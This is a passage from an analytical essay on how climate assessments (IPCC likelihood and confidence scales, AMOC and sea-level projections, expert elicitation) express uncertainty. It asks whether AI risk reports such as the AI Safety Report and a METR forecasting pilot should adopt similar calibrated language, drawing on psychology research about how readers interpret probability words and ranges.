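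Drijfhout and colleagues also noticed that in every extended simulation where the flow had dropped below about 10 million cubic metres per second by 2100, it later shut down. They applied that rule to the models without extended simulations, and estimated that 70% of models were heading for a shutdown under very high emissions, 37% under intermediate emissions and 25% under low emissions. In a *Corrigendum* (2025) they restated these figures as shares of model runs. These shares are not probabilities for the real ocean, because the models leave out some of the same processes and may share the same errors.

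A 2026 study by Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to models that match observations. For intermediate emissions, it projected that the circulation would weaken by 51 ± 8% by 2100, compared with 32 ± 37% in the unweighted models. A 2025 study by another team compared models with observations differently and projected a decline of only 18–43% across all emissions scenarios.

The 51% figure soon caused confusion. In climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026), David Armstrong McKay of the University of Sussex describes how Channel 4 News reported the expected 51% weakening as a more than 50% chance of a "catastrophic slowdown". The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf had separately judged a shutdown more than 50% likely, so two similar numbers with different meanings were circulating.

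*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 meeting where 61 experts discussed the evidence. The experts broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken. They also agreed that about 20 years of direct measurements are too short a record to show whether people have already weakened it. They disagreed about whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point, after which the decline would reinforce itself.

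*Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, November 2026) examines whether some models make the circulation too fragile. Measurements show no significant downward trend, and some of the newest models react too strongly to greenhouse gases and to cleaner air. Drijfhout was a lead author of the 2021 chapter, which lowered its confidence partly because models seemed too stable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks do not claim that the models are probably too fragile, and they describe tests that could settle the question.

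There is now much more evidence than in 2021, but little more agreement about a tipping point. Authors can report both facts using the IPCC's scheme, but not with a single probability.

### Do authors apply the scales consistently?

The 2021 chapter projected that the circulation would decline by 24% by 2100 with low emissions and by 39% with very high emissions, and rated these figures "medium confidence". A few lines later, it reported "low confidence in the models' projected timing and magnitude", so the same paragraph gives two different ratings of how far to trust the 39%.

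The authors also explained why their confidence in the no-collapse finding had fallen, but not why they dropped the likelihood. They could have kept "very unlikely" with medium confidence, as in the 2019 special report.

Part of the problem is that IPCC authors must combine different kinds of uncertainty, as Jebeile and Drouet (2014) note in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, a philosophical analysis of the scheme. They have to express both a gap in the measurements and a dispute over theory in a single word, and the guidance leaves the conversion to their judgement. Two careful teams can therefore reach different ratings without either breaking a rule.

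### Does the scheme hide the tails?

Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to reserve findings with low or very low confidence for "areas of major concern". Critics complain that this pushes dangerous but poorly understood outcomes out of the summaries. Evidence about extremes is nearly always thin, so filtering findings by confidence also filters out extreme outcomes.

The 2013 summary shows how this can happen. Many sea level projections based on the past relationship between sea level and temperature were higher than those from simulations of ice and oceans, some about twice as high. The IPCC authors had low confidence in these higher estimates because scientists disagreed about whether the method was reliable. They mentioned them in one sentence and left them out of the table of projections. An engineer who used only the table would have seen a rise of 0.45–0.82 metres for the end of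 the century with very high emissions, but not the higher estimates.

Defenders can reply that the exception for major concerns exists for cases like this. The same guidance encouraged authors to report the tails. Without a filter, a short summary would fill up with speculation.

Authors can report a number even when confidence in it is low, as the 2021 chapter shows. Beside the usual projections for very high emissions, it printed a separate column labelled "low confidence", which included ice-sheet processes that scientists understand poorly. The upper end of the range in that column was 1.60 metres for 2100, compared with 1.01 in the usual projections, and 4.82 metres for 2150, compared with 1.88. The lower ends were the same. The scales gave the 2013 authors an easy reason to leave the higher estimates out of their table, but did not force them to.

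### The vocabulary of the AI assessments

The AI Safety Report has no comparable scheme for its statements about the future. Bengio and colleagues define no scale for words such as "plausible" at the start of the report, where they explain its scope, review process and independence. The outcomes they call plausible for 2030 (slower, steady or dramatically faster progress) cover almost everything that could happen, so at least one must have a probability of about a third or more, but the reader cannot tell which.

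They also write that current trends are "consistent with continued improvement", which is a very weak claim because a trend can be consistent with several futures. Elsewhere they report that experts disagree or have reached little consensus. Like the IPCC's agreement rating, these phrases give some indication of how much experts agree, but they do not show whether a field is evenly split or a few people dissent.

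Other words are used in place of a probability. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but the half-hour figure is based on an 80% success rate. The IPCC's term for that probability would be "likely".

Bengio and colleagues separate the strength of the evidence from the size of a problem in places. They write that criminals' use of AI-generated content is well documented but data on how common it is are limited. In IPCC terms, those would be two findings with different evidence ratings. They also report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. As in the IPCC's warning about ice sheets, the phrase does not mean that the danger is small.

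The UN experts' phrase "broad consensus" tells readers something about agreement on the text as a whole but little about any one finding.

### Should AI assessments copy the scales?

The best argument for adopting the IPCC's defined likelihood terms is that judgements expressed in them can be shown to be wrong. If AI risk assessments had used the defined term "unlikely" for a fast scenario, critics could have challenged the judgement, and later readers could have checked a series of such judgements against events. Hardly any outcome could show that "plausible" was a mistake. The IPCC's method also lets authors rate the evidence without giving a probability, so adopting it would not force AI experts to invent numbers.

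A serious objection to confidence ratings is that AI research moves quickly, so a rating might be out of date soon after publication and still look authoritative. The IPCC kept "very unlikely" for an abrupt change in the Atlantic from 2007 until 2021, whereas the UK government reported much faster growth in task length within about six months of the Safety Report's evidence cutoff. Undefined words go out of date just as quickly, though, and the change is harder to notice. Printing the evidence cutoff beside each rating would help more than leaving the rating out.

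Another objection is that AI researchers have few independent lines of evidence. Several estimates of the pace of progress rely on similar tests of software tasks, so ten papers may amount to one line of evidence. Honest ratings of the evidence would often be "limited" or "medium". If AI writers also copied the rule that limits the reporting of low-confidence findings, they might cut the scenarios that most need attention.

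Likelihoods are harder to carry over from climate to AI assessments than confidence ratings are. IPCC authors usually state what would happen if emissions followed a given path, and leave the path itself to governments. AI assessments have no agreed set of paths for investment, computer chips or regulation. Calling an AI outcome in 2030 "unlikely" without stating such assumptions would therefore mix a judgement about technology with a guess about politics and money. Mastrandrea and colleagues also noted that people may interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences are severe.

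Ratings of evidence and agreement avoid most of these difficulties. They describe existing research, so writers can make them without predicting what governments or companies will do.

### One AI finding in IPCC form

The Safety Report's claim that progress could "accelerate dramatically" if AI speeds up AI research links a cause to an effect. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate causes and effects separately. The effect here can be the 40-hour scenario defined earlier.

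| Judgement | What the AI sources offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that AI speeds up AI research | Wide use by developers, one trial with no gain, other studies with gains | A rating of limited, medium or robust |
| Evidence that a speed-up would bring 40-hour tasks by mid-2027 | Trend lines and an assumed rate of acceleration | A rating, and a basis for the size of the speed-up |
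| Agreement | Four scenarios, expert interviews and differing forecasts | How many experts hold which view, and why |
| Confidence | None | A level, or a reason for not giving one |
| Likelihood | None for the scenarios | A probability, or a reason for not giving one |

An IPCC-style version might read: "AI tools are speeding up AI research (medium evidence, low agreement). If the speed-up is large enough, AI systems could complete 40-hour software tasks by June 2027 (limited evidence, low agreement). We assign no likelihood because there is no agreed method for estimating the size of the speed-up. This assessment uses evidence up to December 2025."

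These ratings are illustrative, and the Safety Report's writers might choose others. Someone who finds the trial that showed no gains unconvincing could argue for "medium agreement" in the first sentence, and someone who thinks we can learn little about research from the programming studies could argue for "limited evidence". Either objection would concern a particular body of research, and the writers would have to answer it in their traceable account.

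Mastrandrea and colleagues accept expert judgement as a basis for a likelihood. Bengio and colleagues report the pilot study's forecasts of very fast progress, but do not say whether the forecasts are good enough to support a probability of their own.

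## Deciding whether to give a probability

After rating its evidence, an assessment team still has to decide whether to attach a probability to a scenario. Climate scientists argued over this in *Nature* in 2001. The year before, a team working for the IPCC used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions to write 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The team held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

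### The case for giving a number

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, summarise the worry among supporters of this view that officials who get no judgement from experts will make their own, and that politics will shape it.

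The history of RCP8.5 supports this prediction. Its creators gave it no probability, and many researchers later treated it as the expected future.

A minister reading the OECD's four AI scenarios could wrongly assign them equal probabilities, which would give fast progress a 25% chance. The UK government's set has five scenarios, one of them fast, so the same method would give 20%. But those five follow three trajectories, one of them fast, so counting trajectories would give 33%. The minister's probability would depend on how the writers had divided up the future, not on anything about AI.

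Working out a probability can also make experts take extremes more seriously. Lempert and colleagues describe a 2001 estimate of climate sensitivity by Andronova and Schlesinger, who used a simple climate model to reproduce the temperatures observed since 1856. The spread of possible values was much wider than the IPCC's range. This fits the psychological finding that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty.

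*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history written mostly by former IPCC authors, describes the guidance that Schneider and Richard Moss wrote for the IPCC's 2001 report. The guidance defined confidence as a probability, so "medium confidence" meant a chance of 33–67%. The IPCC has since dropped that definition, so "medium confidence" in the 2021 report does not mean roughly even odds.

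### The case for withholding one

Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios. The scenario team thought that probabilities would mislead because societies are reflexive, meaning that people react to what they expect to happen. A forecast about ice does not affect the ice, but a forecast that emissions will probably soar might persuade governments to cut them, which would make the forecast wrong.

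AI forecasts have the same problem. If a respected panel announced a 20% chance of runaway progress, some governments might restrict the sale of chips and others might spend more to get ahead.

Forecasters can avoid part of the difficulty by making their estimates conditional, as the IPCC does with its emissions paths. An AI forecaster could estimate the chance of fast progress "if no major government restricts training". Readers would still need some idea of how likely that condition is, so Schneider's problem would then apply to the condition.

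The objection also separates nature and society too sharply. Ha-Duong (2012), in *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments*, argues that deep uncertainty affects all sciences, including those that study nature. For example, scientists still cannot agree on the odds of rapid ice loss from ice sheets. Some people, on the other hand, consistently do well at forecasting political events in tournaments. But most tournament questions close within a year or so, so good scores do not show that anyone can forecast emissions in 2100.

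Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues answer the worry about politics more directly, arguing that officials find a probability most credible when it suits their existing values and priorities. If so, publishing a number won't stop politically motivated estimates, because officials can choose whichever expert they like. They also warn of what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", in which people mistake a number that summarises an abstract idea for a fact about the world. Their essay doesn't measure how often officials do either of these things.

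Writers can tell readers something about likelihood without giving a number. Lempert and colleagues rank 2.5 °C as a more probable value for climate sensitivity than 4.5 °C, but give no percentage for either. The OECD could have made a similar statement about AI, since its interviewees mostly expected the two middle scenarios. Bengio and colleagues report little expert consensus on which path is most likely. That is a good reason not to give a percentage for each scenario, but a weaker reason to leave out what the OECD's interviewees expected.

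### Starting from the policy

Researchers who study decision making under deep uncertainty prefer to start with the available policies and look for the conditions under which each would fail. They consider probabilities only at the end, and only where these would change the choice. In the approach they call "predict-then-act", by contrast, experts first agree on probabilities and officials then choose the policy that does best on average.

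Both approaches can use the same model runs. Lempert and colleagues imagine an analyst who runs a model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. To predict and then act, the analyst would report how often each outcome occurred. To test a policy, the analyst would sort the runs by whether the policy worked, then describe what the failures had in common.

In a 2002 study of strategies for cutting emissions, Lempert and Schlesinger found that the best near-term choice depended mainly on the probabilities of drastic climate damage and of a highly variable climate. Officials could make that choice without resolving most of the other uncertainties.

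Lempert and colleagues accept that this method is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act, because analysts choose which models, inputs and policies to test, and the comparison leaves out any option nobody thought of. They think predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can define the limits of a problem, or where officials have few ways to hedge.

An assessment team cannot fully follow this approach because it writes for many governments with different policies in mind. A probability that makes no difference to one government may determine another's decision. If the team gives no probabilities, each government has to find its own experts to estimate them.

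### Reporting the disagreement

A team can also publish several probabilities and show how far apart they are. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) calls this spread *ambiguity*. It arises when reasonable analysts reach different probability distributions from the same facts, and nobody can say with confidence how much weight each distribution deserves.

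The economist Daniel Ellsberg introduced the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose one jar holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first jar whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second jar can explain this, because if red has less than an even chance, black must have more. These people treat a 50% chance that they can check differently from one that is only a guess.

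For sea level, Kopp and colleagues compare four distributions for 2100 that differ in how they treat the ice sheets. Two use sets of ice-sheet models, one allows for the collapse of tall ice cliffs into the sea, and one uses structured expert judgement. Under very high emissions, the four distributions differ most at the upper end.

The IPCC combined such distributions in a *probability box*, or p-box, which is an envelope around all of them. Suppose one method gives a 66% chance that sea level will rise by 0.6–0.9 metres, and another gives a 66% chance of 0.7–1.6 metres. The envelope runs from 0.6 to 1.6 metres. Whichever method is right, the chance that the true figure falls inside is at least 66%. The IPCC arrived at the upper end of 1.60 metres in its "low confidence" column this way.

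The width of the probability box shows how much the methods disagree, but not whether they all left out the same process. A single outlying method can also widen the box considerably. The IPCC dealt with the outliers by drawing a narrower box, which it rated medium confidence, and a wider one, which it rated low confidence.

Older IPCC reports show what can go wrong when authors give a likelihood too early. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might be in danger, and wrote that there was no way to know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The first three IPCC reports nevertheless described a large Antarctic contribution within a century as "unlikely", "very unlikely" or of "low" likelihood, and left rapid ice loss out of their sea-level tables. Kopp and colleagues conclude that these reports treated an ambiguous outcome as an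 improbable one. Events have not shown that "unlikely" was wrong, but coastal planners would have read it as reassurance based on evidence, which scientists mostly lacked.

Several of these researchers also worked on the IPCC's 2021 sea-level projections, so they are partly defending their own method when they argue that it will help policymakers. They also point out that ambiguity is smaller for the next few decades and under lower emissions. A team can therefore give a single probability for 2040 and several for 2100 in the same report.

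### How to collect a probability from experts

When researchers cannot get a probability from data and models, they can ask people for one through a structured process called *expert elicitation*. The organisers first define the event precisely enough that everyone could later agree on whether it had happened. They choose the participants, give them the same background material and ask each one privately for a probability. For a quantity such as metres of sea-level rise, they ask instead for low, middle and high values, each with a stated chance. Participants also write down their reasons, and in some designs they read one another's and revise their answers.

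The organisers then combine the answers. They can weight everyone equally, or they can first ask questions with known answers and give more weight to people whose confidence matched their accuracy, such as those who were right about nine times in ten when they said they were 90% sure.

The weights given to experts can greatly change their combined estimate. Suppose one expert says 5% and another says 30%. Equal weights give 17.5%. If the first expert did much better on test questions with known answers and gets three-quarters of the weight, the average drops to about 11%. But a good score on such questions is only indirect evidence that someone can judge an unprecedented event.

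Some critics say that elicitation turns a collection of guesses into a precise number. That criticism is fair when a report prints only the combined figure, but less fair when the organisers also publish the spread of answers and the reasons for them, because readers can then see the guesses.

### The pilot behind the 8% and the 20%

The Safety Report's forecasts of very fast AI progress come from a small elicitation that METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The 18 participants were 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters.

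The organisers invited the experts for their experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done machine-learning research. METR notes that these experts do not represent AI experts in general. People who spend their time forecasting AI may also be unusually inclined to take fast progress seriously. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency or scored well on a public forecasting site.

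Participants estimated the chance that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power developers use with improvements in their methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Because old and new models differ so much, the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two models perform equally well.

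By rough estimates, this event would require much faster progress than in recent years. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and one estimate puts the gain from better methods at about threefold a year. Together, these increase effective compute 15-fold a year, or about 11 million-fold in six years. Achieving the same increase in two years would require growth of about 3,400-fold a year. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. If it stayed at fivefold a year, better methods would have to provide a gain of about 675-fold a year instead of threefold.

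The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. These figures are high for such an extreme event, and some participants may have been picturing a less extreme one. METR found signs in participants' written reasons that they interpreted the concepts differently. Experts generally took the event to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split.

The samples are also tiny. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so a median of 20% could come from middle answers of 19% and 21%, or of 5% and 35%.

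These figures also can't be used for the 40-hour scenario, because the pilot asked about a different event with a different deadline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of 2027, so a burst of progress that began in 2028 would not count. The probability participants would give to such a burst at any time up to 2030 must be at least as high as the figures they gave.

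Other forecasts give mixed evidence about the accuracy of such groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both kinds of forecaster had underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results.

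### What an average hides

An assessment team that wants one number might average the two groups' medians, 8% and 20%, to get 14%. Weighting the medians by group size gives about 13%, so the method of averaging hardly matters here. But a reader who sees only the 14% can't tell whether everyone agreed on it or one group's median was lower and the other's higher.

The difference between the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% matters to a minister deciding whether to pay for a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs £10 million now and would prevent £100 million of damage if very fast progress occurs. On average, it pays for itself if the chance is above 10%. It is therefore worth buying at the experts' 20% or at the 14% average, but not at the superforecasters' 8%, which makes the expected saving only £8 million. A minister who sees only the average won't know that the decision depends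 on which group to trust.

At other prices, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. At £5 million, both groups' figures support the precaution, and at £25 million neither group's do, so the minister can decide without an average.

The method of averaging matters much more when forecasts are further apart. The pilot also asked about four extreme events in society, such as the world's energy use halving or doubling in a single year. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Using 0.5% and 18%, the ordinary average is about 9%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together) is 3%. Both are standard ways of combining forecasts, but either figure alone would hide how little the groups agreed. The gap remained when forecasters assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the groups disagree about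 the effects of fast AI as well as its likelihood.

### What the conditional estimate implies

The pilot also asked how likely very fast progress would be if tests showed AI systems outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. Bengio and colleagues write that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" in such scenarios, but don't say which group of forecasters they mean. METR attributes the 18% to the superforecasters, up from 8%, and gives 20.5% for the experts, up from 20%.

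The law of total probability connects these figures. Call very fast progress F and the month-long research result C. Then:

P(F) = P(F if C) × P(C) + P(F if not C) × P(not C)

For the superforecasters, the left side is 8% and P(F if C) is 18%. The two unknowns are how likely they think C is, and how likely they think F is without C. Because the second cannot be below zero, P(C) can be at most 8 ÷ 18, or about 44%. A superforecaster with these two estimates must therefore think AI is more likely than not to fail to reach C in time.

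Each possible value of P(C) fixes the chance of very fast progress without C:

| Chance that AI reaches C | Chance of F without C, superforecasters | Chance of F without C, experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 19.9% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 19.7% |
| 90% | Impossible | 15.5% |

The experts may have given these figures because they were already almost sure that AI would reach C, in which case assuming it would add nothing, or because they thought that the test result had little bearing on very fast progress. The second reason need not mean that they doubted the value of automated research. They put the chance of very fast progress above 50% when the condition was instead that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They may not have trusted a test on month-long projects to show that AI could do the whole job.

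These sums are only a rough guide. The law applies to one person's consistent beliefs, but the median participant on one question may not be the median participant on the next, so a group's medians can violate it slightly. With only 10 superforecasters, the 44% limit could easily change.

Still, a minister would learn more from the conditional figures than from the average. If tests showed that AI had reached C, the two groups would be only 2.5 points apart, rather than 12. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of their disagreement about acceleration. A failure to reach C might settle much less. If both groups had given C a 20% chance, a failure would leave them at 5.5% and 19.9%, slightly further apart than before.

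The minister can also use a different probability for C. Suppose the minister trusts the superforecasters' 18% but, after reading newer evidence, thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will reach C. That contributes 12.6 percentage points. The remaining 30% can add at most 2.4 points, because the superforecasters' chance of F without C must be below their overall 8%. The minister's estimate is then between about 13% and 15%. This is close to the average of the two groups' estimates, but the minister knows which assumption produced it and can change it when the evidence about C changes.

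## Choosing words and numbers readers will understand

Readers may not understand a probability the way a team meant it. Suppose the team puts the chance of a fast scenario at 10%. It could write "10%", "a small chance" or "unlikely", which the IPCC's scale defines as 0 to 33%. Psychologists have tested how people read such phrases, often using sentences from IPCC reports.

### Readers pull the words towards the middle

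Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. After each sentence, participants gave the probability they thought the IPCC authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group had no guidance. Another could click a button to open the IPCC's table of probability terms. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence.

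The table below gives the median answers. The "word alone" column combines the groups whose text had no numbers, including the group that could open the table.

| Term | IPCC range | Median answer, word alone | Median answer, word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

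When the terms appeared without numbers, the typical reader came close to the intended meanings of "likely" and "very likely" but saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One test sentence was the IPCC's 2007 judgement that a large abrupt change in the Atlantic overturning circulation was very unlikely this century. A reader who gave "very unlikely" its median value would have put the chance at one in three. Readers also varied widely, and a quarter put "very likely" below 70%.

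Awkward test sentences might have caused some of the trouble, though the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. They had reworded four sentences to get enough examples of the low-probability terms, and three of these became double negatives, such as one that called it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent.

Budescu and three colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages, because students and staff in one American university town are a narrow sample. They published the results in 2014, and Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarised them for an IPCC meeting in Oslo. Almost 11,000 people each read eight IPCC sentences. In all 25 samples, they took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC authors had intended.

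This misreading makes well-supported findings seem less certain and improbable outcomes seem more likely. Readers therefore overestimate the probability of a fast scenario, which makes it seem more alarming.

### Printing the numbers in the sentence

Putting numbers beside the words helped readers in both studies. In Illinois, the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges dropped from 53% to 41%. In the international study, readers who saw the numbers matched the IPCC's definitions more often, distinguished the terms more clearly and agreed more closely with readers of other languages. Agreement across languages matters for reports that officials in dozens of countries read in translation.

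The clickable table helped readers much less than putting numbers in the sentence. Assessment teams can expect a similarly small gain if they define their terms only in an introduction or annex.

Adding numbers did not solve the problem, though. Readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was still 17% when the range of 0–10% was printed beside it. In the international study, fewer than half of the answers for every term fell within the IPCC's range, even with the numbers in the text.

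Writers could instead redefine the words to match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used the answers of more than 300 Americans in the international survey to work out where people naturally draw the line between one term and the next. Under the new definitions, "very unlikely" covered 0–15%, and "very likely" began at 65% or 75%, depending on the method. When the researchers tested these definitions on the British and Australian answers, 41–50% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's, even though these readers had seen the IPCC's table.

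Some of that gain comes from the wider range, because an estimate is more likely to fall within 65–100% than within 90–100%. The new definitions also carry less information, since a scientist who is 95% sure would have to use a term that covers 70% as well. And "very likely" would no longer mean what it meant in earlier reports.

Printing a number also avoids confusion for officials who read several kinds of assessment, because each institution has its own scale of terms. Ho and colleagues report that "unlikely" at the time meant 20–45% to the US National Intelligence Council and 15–20% to the UK's Defence Intelligence. The IPCC calls a 10% outcome "unlikely", but the same outcome was "very unlikely" on the American scale and fell into a gap between two terms on the British one.

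The range given with a term can also be narrower than the term's full range. Budescu, Broomell and Por gave one group the IPCC's full ranges and another group ranges only 5 or 10 percentage points wide. The second group in turn interpreted the terms more narrowly. Budescu later advised the IPCC to let authors use narrower ranges when they know enough. "Unlikely (5–15%)" is consistent with the IPCC's scale and more useful to a planner than "unlikely (0–33%)".

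### What "unlikely" brings to mind

Readers can understand a probability roughly correctly and still disregard the outcome. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 UK residents, comparing negative phrases, such as "it is unlikely", with positive ones of similar strength, such as "there is a small possibility".

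In one task, participants completed a sentence about a flood by choosing a reason. When the sentence began "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91% chose the reason against a flood, which was that the area was far from the river. When it used "there is a small possibility" instead, only 21% chose that reason. Yet the two phrases suggested nearly the same probability, 19% and 15% on average.

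In another experiment, 481 people saw a chart of how many climate models had produced each amount of sea-level rise. One group named an "unlikely" amount, and the other named an amount with "a small possibility". Six in ten people in the "unlikely" group chose an amount that no model had produced, compared with about one in ten in the other group. Most participants understood the chart, and those who did chose such amounts as often as the rest. So when a report calls an outcome "unlikely", readers may think it lies beyond the evidence, even when several models support it.

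The phrase also made scientists seem divided. In a further experiment, 802 people read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about warming of 3 °C:

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers whose attention went to 3 °C happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" of reaching it | 59 | 75% |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching it | 62 | 79% |
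| "Likely" not to reach it | 40 | 39% |

The number worked at least as well as the positive phrase. Rewording the sentence to say what is likely did not help, though IPCC authors do this far more often than they write "unlikely".

Like "unlikely", the IPCC's label "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" probably draws readers' attention to reasons the outcome won't happen. When Juanchich and colleagues tested the phrase "the likelihood is low" for a flood, 86% of readers chose a reason why the flood would not happen. The IPCC's 2021 report used "low likelihood" 115 times and "unlikely" 99 times.

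Positive wording isn't neutral either, because it prompts readers to think of reasons why the event will happen. Whether that is fair depends on the evidence. Juanchich and colleagues accept that "unlikely" suits a claim that readers can safely dismiss, such as the idea that today's climate change is natural. It suits an outcome such as rapid ice loss much less well, because there is little evidence about that outcome, rather than evidence against it.

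In the four-version experiment, readers were about equally concerned whichever wording they saw. In a later experiment, positive wording raised concern, but its effect on how much scientists seemed to agree shrank or disappeared when the projection went beyond what participants already expected. A fast AI scenario goes beyond what many readers expect, so positive wording may not make scientists seem more united about it.

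### From reading to acting

Nearly all of these experiments measured what people understood or felt rather than what they did. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier computer game in which players decided whether to evacuate an area threatened by a landslide. Players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" evacuated less often than those who read that it had "a small probability". Juanchich (2020) reports that participants trusted positive wording, such as "a small probability", more and blamed its providers less after a wrong decision. But they found negative wording, such as "unlikely", more useful for deciding, which makes sense if "unlikely" sounds like advice to do nothing.

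Evacuating in a game takes only a few clicks, but a minister who acts on a false alarm has to explain the expense. A phrase could therefore affect real budgets less than it affects choices in a game, or more if a busy minister remembers only the adjective.

### How readers picture a range

A range such as 2–5 °C leaves readers to imagine how the probability is spread within it. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015, *At Home on the Range?*) showed participants a range and asked whether all values in it were equally likely, the central values were more likely, or the extremes were. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers with no other clues split fairly evenly between the first two answers, and a small minority thought the extremes most likely. People who were better with numbers tended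 to favour the central values.

How readers think probability is spread within a range affects how likely they think its upper end is. If the IPCC's very likely range of 2–5 °C for climate sensitivity holds 90% of the probability, a reader who spreads that evenly would give 4.5–5 °C a 15% chance, while a reader who imagines a symmetrical bell curve would give it about 9%.

Some readers focus on the worst figure in a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews early research by Johnson and Slovic in which Americans read that a chemical in drinking water had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing cancer, but that the true risk could be zero or as high as 10 in 1,000,000. About half of them thought the highest number was correct, although the message gave 1 in 1,000,000 as the most likely estimate.

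Readers' motives and worldviews can also affect how they picture an ambiguous range. *Seeing what you want to see* reports this effect in two experiments, even after the researchers allowed for skill with numbers. The effect weakened when the display made the correct interpretation clear. A minister who dislikes regulation and one who favours it could therefore read "2027 to 2040" as support for opposite policies. A sentence explaining which part of the range is most probable would make that less likely.

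Adding a best estimate to a range makes more readers imagine a bell curve. This helps when the experts think the middle of the range is most likely, but it misleads readers when the experts have no view about the shape of the distribution, as with some sea-level projections in which methods disagree about ice sheets.

### Why wide ranges can sound less certain

A wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but many readers take it as a sign that the forecaster doesn't know. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on this with about 1,000 people, mostly students in Britain and Norway and paid online workers in the United States. In five of the experiments, participants compared forecasts from imaginary teams of scientists. For example, one team might predict warming of 1.1–6.4 °C and another 2.2–5.4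 °C.

The wider forecast must be at least as likely to be right as the narrower one, because it includes every value in the narrower one. Yet most participants said the narrow forecast conveyed more certainty, and only about 40% chose the wide one even when asked which was more certain to be correct. In one experiment, participants also thought the team with the narrow range had more expertise.

These forecasts gave no probability for either range. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people rated a wide range with a 90% probability as more certain than a narrow one with 50%. Giving the probability beside the range therefore seems to correct much of the misreading.

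Løhre and colleagues suggest giving both a narrow range and a wide one as a compromise, though this makes the message more complicated. The IPCC's 2021 sea-level projections come close to this, with a wider "low confidence" range beside the usual one. The 2026 AI Safety Report gives only a wide range when it calls everything from slowing progress to dramatic acceleration plausible. On this evidence, many readers will conclude that its writers don't know much, and will learn little about which futures those writers consider more probable.

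### Best cases, worst cases and trust

Scientists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, using a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Everyone read a forecast of sea-level rise over the next 100 years. One group saw only the most likely figure, about 4 feet. A second group also saw a worst case, and a third saw a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet.

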